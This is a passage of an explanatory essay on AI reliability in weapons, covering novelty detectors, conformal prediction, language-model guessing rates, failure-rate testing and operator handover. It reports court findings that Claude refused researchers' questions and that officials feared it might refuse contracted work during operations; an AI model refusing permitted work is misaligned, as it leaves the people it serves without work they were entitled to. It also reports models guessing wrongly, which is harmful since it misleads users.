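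On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two to one, a separate designation under a different law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as finding that officials "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that officials feared deaths if Claude refused during an operation.

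The two sides were therefore using "reliable" in different senses. Anthropic was 
concerned that a model might attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon that it might not carry out an order. Reducing one risk could increase the other. A model that stops whenever a scene looks unfamiliar would make fewer wrongful attacks but would also fail to act more often, and an enemy could exploit this by making scenes look unfamiliar. Neither ruling depended on how well Claude can tell a fighter from a civilian. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 10 November that a think tank aligned with President Trump was urging the judges to refuse.

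## Recognising an unfamiliar case and handing it to a person

A system that can't be trusted with every new case might still be useful if it could flag new cases and leave them to a person. Van Diggelen proposed to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that the machine alert its operator whenever it was uncertain or met a situation missing from its training set. He expected the operator to learn over time what the machine can and can't do, and when to step in. This approach requires a detector that flags the right cases and a person with enough time and attention to deal with them.

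### A score and a threshold

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score that should be higher the less the input resembles the training data. Engineers choose a threshold, and the system hands any case that scores above it to a person. The detector can raise a false alarm about a familiar case or miss an unfamiliar one, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Engineers can measure false alarms on ordinary data, but to measure misses they need unfamiliar cases, and nobody has thought to collect the ones that matter most.

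The simplest score is the network's own confidence. A classifier calculates a raw number z for each category and turns these numbers into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose a network has only two categories, apple and chair, and a photograph of a banana scores 5 for apple and 1 for chair. The softmax formula turns these scores into a 98% probability, or confidence, that the banana is an apple. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so they show only how much more the banana resembles an apple than a chair. When Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed confidence as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs in 2016, they found that a network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

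Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of network becomes almost certain about nearly any input if one multiplies the input's values by a large enough number. Far from the training data, where there are no examples to correct it, the network's raw score for each category changes at a constant rate as the multiplier increases, so the gap between the top category and the others keeps growing.

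A real apple might give raw numbers of 12 and 8, which also works out at 98%. Weitang Liu and colleagues (2020) therefore used the logarithm of the sum in the formula as a score, because it reflects the overall size of the raw numbers. It is about 12 for the apple and 5 for the banana. They tested it on a network trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles, with the threshold set to let through 95% of familiar pictures. Confidence also let through 51% of unfamiliar pictures, while the new score let through 33%. Training the network further on a large collection of unrelated pictures, as examples of what to flag, cut this to 3%, though engineers can supply examples only of the kinds of novelty they can find.

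Kai Xu and colleagues (2024) tested a method called SCALE on a network trained on ImageNet. SCALE adjusts the network's internal activity before calculating Liu's score. The table shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that each detector wrongly accepted, again with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | New categories similar to the old ones | Very different pictures |
|---|---|---|
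| Confidence | 66% | 51% |
| SCALE | 60% | 17% |

SCALE was much better at detecting pictures that looked nothing like the training data, but hardly better at detecting those that looked similar to it. Missing the similar ones is more dangerous, because a new kind of lorry that looks rather like a missile launcher is likely to get a plausible wrong label.

Another method, which can fail badly, is to train a network to estimate how probable each picture is and flag the improbable ones. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than their training photographs.

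A system can also get an unfamiliar case right. A network that had learned to count would add bananas correctly even if it had never seen one, so flagging them would waste someone's time. A detector that works from the picture would miss a jug of water and alcohol, which looks just like a jug of water, even though the volumes of the two liquids don't add up when mixed. Detectors mostly measure how closely a new case resembles familiar ones, but an analogy works only if the same relation holds in the new case.

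### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a network sorts photographs into apples, pears and lemons, and an engineer wants the sets to be right at least 80% of the time. The engineer takes nine labelled photographs that the network has not trained on. Each one's score is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right label. In increasing order, the scores are

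0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70, 0.85

Suppose a tenth photograph arrives without a label. If it comes from the same distribution as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, with a score no higher than 0.70. With n labelled photographs and a permitted error rate α, the engineer uses the score in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

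The engineer doesn't know the tenth photograph's right label, so the system tries all three and keeps each one that would score 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%. If the network gives 90% to apple, 7% to pear and 3% to lemon, the set contains only "apple" and the system can answer. If it gives 48%, 41% and 11%, the set contains "apple" and "pear", and the system can pass the photograph to a person.

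The guarantee holds even if the network is bad, though a bad network will produce larger sets and hand over more cases. But it applies only to the average over all photographs. The sets could be right for 84% of common photographs and never right for a rare kind that makes up 5% of the total, and the average would still be about 80%.

The argument about ten equally likely places fails when the new photograph is not drawn like the old ones. If it shows a banana, none of the three labels is right, so the set can't contain the right answer. In fog, the right labels may get lower probabilities. If half the foggy photographs score above 0.70, the sets are right only half the time, and a user can't tell this from looking at them. For old and new distributions P and Q,

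chance that the set is right on Q ≥ 80% − D(P, Q)

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. A distance of 30 percentage points still guarantees 50%. For a kind of photograph that P never produces, the distance is 100 points and nothing remains of the guarantee, much as the earlier bound on errors became uninformative for bananas.

Researchers have found ways around the loss of the guarantee, but each has limits. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) showed that engineers can restore it by weighting their examples when they set the threshold, if they know how much more or less often each kind of case turns up in use than in those examples. This doesn't work for a kind of case they have no examples of. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021) instead adjusted the threshold after every prediction, making the sets larger after an error and slightly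 smaller after a success. This keeps the long-run error rate near its target however the world changes, though errors may cluster just after a change. It also requires the right answer soon after each prediction, which a shop will have when it forecasts the next day's sales, but a drone crew may never learn who was in a vehicle they hit.

### How often language models guess

A language model can hand a question back by answering that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do this on factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. The company calls its measure the hallucination rate:

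wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The rate excludes correct answers, so it shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer. The table adds Artificial Analysis' figures for Claude, from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and for OpenAI's models, from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Guessing rate, late 2026 |
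|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

These differences are far larger than those in general ability. On the company's index of overall performance, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59, with GPT-6.2 Astra slightly ahead of both. Guessing less also raises a model's score on the index, but according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* this makes up only 5% of the score. The gap between 11% and 59% therefore accounts for about 2.4 points.

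Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The model with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers among the other 40, so about 3% of the answers it gives are wrong. The model with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of the answers it gives.

A model could reach a guessing rate of zero by declining every question, so the company also reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Claude got more questions right (about 65%, against 59% for Gemini) but also more wrong (about 17%, against 5%).

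Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the cost of being wrong. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above

c ÷ (1 + c)

If wrong answers aren't penalised, any guess is worth making. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames this kind of grading for encouraging developers to build models that attempt every question. The net score penalises a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one (c = 1), so a model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty is 99 times the reward, it should answer only when it is at least 99% sure.

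Models of similar ability differ so much in how often they decline to answer that developers can probably change this rate without making a model much less capable. But these tests measure recall. A model that declines to name an obscure court case may still confidently apply the usual alphabet to a puzzle that uses a reordered one, because it has an answer to the puzzle and the mistake is in the rule it used.

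### What 3,000 successes establish

If a detector can't catch every unfamiliar case, engineers need to know how often the whole system fails. Suppose they run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be just under 5%. The engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so demonstrating a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million trials. A single failure raises the limit for 3,000 trials to about 0.16%, and bringing it back to 0.1% would require about 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures.

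The trials must be independent. If the 3,000 consist of 100 nearly identical pictures from each of 30 flights, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, which would show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

They must also resemble the conditions of use. If a fraction q of real cases belongs to a kind that the engineers never tested, all they can say is that

failure rate in use ≤ (1 − q) · 0.1% + q · 100%

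With q at 2%, the limit is 2.1%, and running another million trials of the old kind would hardly lower it. Testing a few cases of the missing kind would help more. Van Diggelen recommended red teaming, in which people outside the development team look for situations the developers overlooked. Red teaming finds weaknesses but doesn't produce a failure rate, because the team picks cases for their difficulty rather than in proportion to how often they occur.

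Calder told the Lords that nobody really knows how a system will behave until people use it in the real world. Ramchurn agreed that only testing in war could show whether such systems give a military advantage. If so, the first users would be doing part of the testing.

### Rules for testing weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests that give sufficient confidence that an autonomous weapon will work as expected against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further instructions from its operator. The directive doesn't specify a number of trials or a maximum failure rate, so officials decide how much confidence is sufficient.

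The 2012 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, along with jamming and decoys, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Listing such situations doesn't give testers a way to sample them.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

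British policy is similarly general. The House of Lords committee concluded that testing autonomous weapons against every possible scenario may be impossible, and asked for standards covering data quality, among other things. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK Government promised to review its testing standards and update them where necessary. It also accepted that a model may need retraining, and therefore retesting, if forces change where or how they use it.

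Retraining also raises the legal question of when a changed weapon needs a new review. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The British government says a fresh review would be appropriate if an update materially changes a weapon. The Lords had asked for thresholds that would trigger a fresh review, especially for weapons that keep learning in use. The government answered that its reviews would need to adapt to such systems, but it set no threshold.

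Setting a trigger for review is difficult. The size of a change in the weights can be misleading, because Generalist AI's robot learned new tasks from a tiny change. Repeating the usual test and ordering a review only if the score moves could also miss important changes, since a test of that kind missed the large differences among the 100 copies of BERT. A better trigger would combine a fixed set of tests, including some unlike the training data, with any change in the weapon's targets or area of use. Similarly, under the American directive, a modified weapon may need senior officials' approval again if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

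Frequent retraining makes this testing harder. The 3,000 successes count only for the version of the network that was tested, so each new version needs its own 3,000. A unit that retrains every two weeks would have to run more than 200 trials a day to keep up. Engineers can run that many trials with recorded pictures, but hardly with live flights.

### Whether the person can take over

A correct alert is useless if it comes too late for a person to act on it. Ramchurn called it irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside machines that act in less than a second. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 67 miles per hour, a car travels 57 metres in the shortest of those times and about 770 metres in the longest. Drivers might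 react faster in an emergency, but they would also have to work out what was wrong.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. Its software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. This switching could have been a sign of an unfamiliar case, but the car sounded no alert until 0.2 seconds before it hit her. The safety operator had been looking at her phone. The investigators thought an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash, so an earlier alert might have helped.

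Ramchurn described the same danger for drone pilots, who come to rely on the machine while the risk is low and are then unprepared when the risk suddenly rises. Making the machine more reliable can make this worse, because people more often miss things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search pictures of cluttered luggage for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

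Most alerts would be false, as with alarms about rare targets, though their frequency might keep operators awake. Suppose a drone feed shows 1,000 scenes an hour, ten of them unfamiliar but similar to the training data. A detector with SCALE's error rates would flag about four of the ten, along with about 50 familiar scenes. The operator would get an alert nearly every minute and would soon have good reason to expect the next one to be false.

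Testing only the machine won't reveal such problems. Ramchurn told the Lords that existing test methods don't suit AI that works alongside people, and he blamed human error for most crashes of Britain's Watchkeeper drones. A fair trial would have tired operators use the system for a whole shift with few real surprises, and measure how often the operators and system together handle those surprises correctly.

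Van Diggelen suggested "prior control" for cases where there is no time for a handover. Before the mission, the commander works out what might happen and tells the machine what to do in each case. Nobody can list every surprise, but a single default, such as holding fire, can cover everything not on the list. A default also works when jamming has cut the link to the operator, provided the detector picks up that something is wrong.

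How much harm a system does by stopping by default depends on the task. If a drone breaks off, it misses a target, but if a ship's gun holds fire against an unfamiliar missile, the ship may be lost. The British government accepts that fast air-defence systems may warrant more autonomy than weapons in a city. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, goes further and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. However, a Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always involved in critical decisions. Handing a case to a person works best far from such emergencies, for example when an analyst can spend an hour on each satellite picture the system has flagged.
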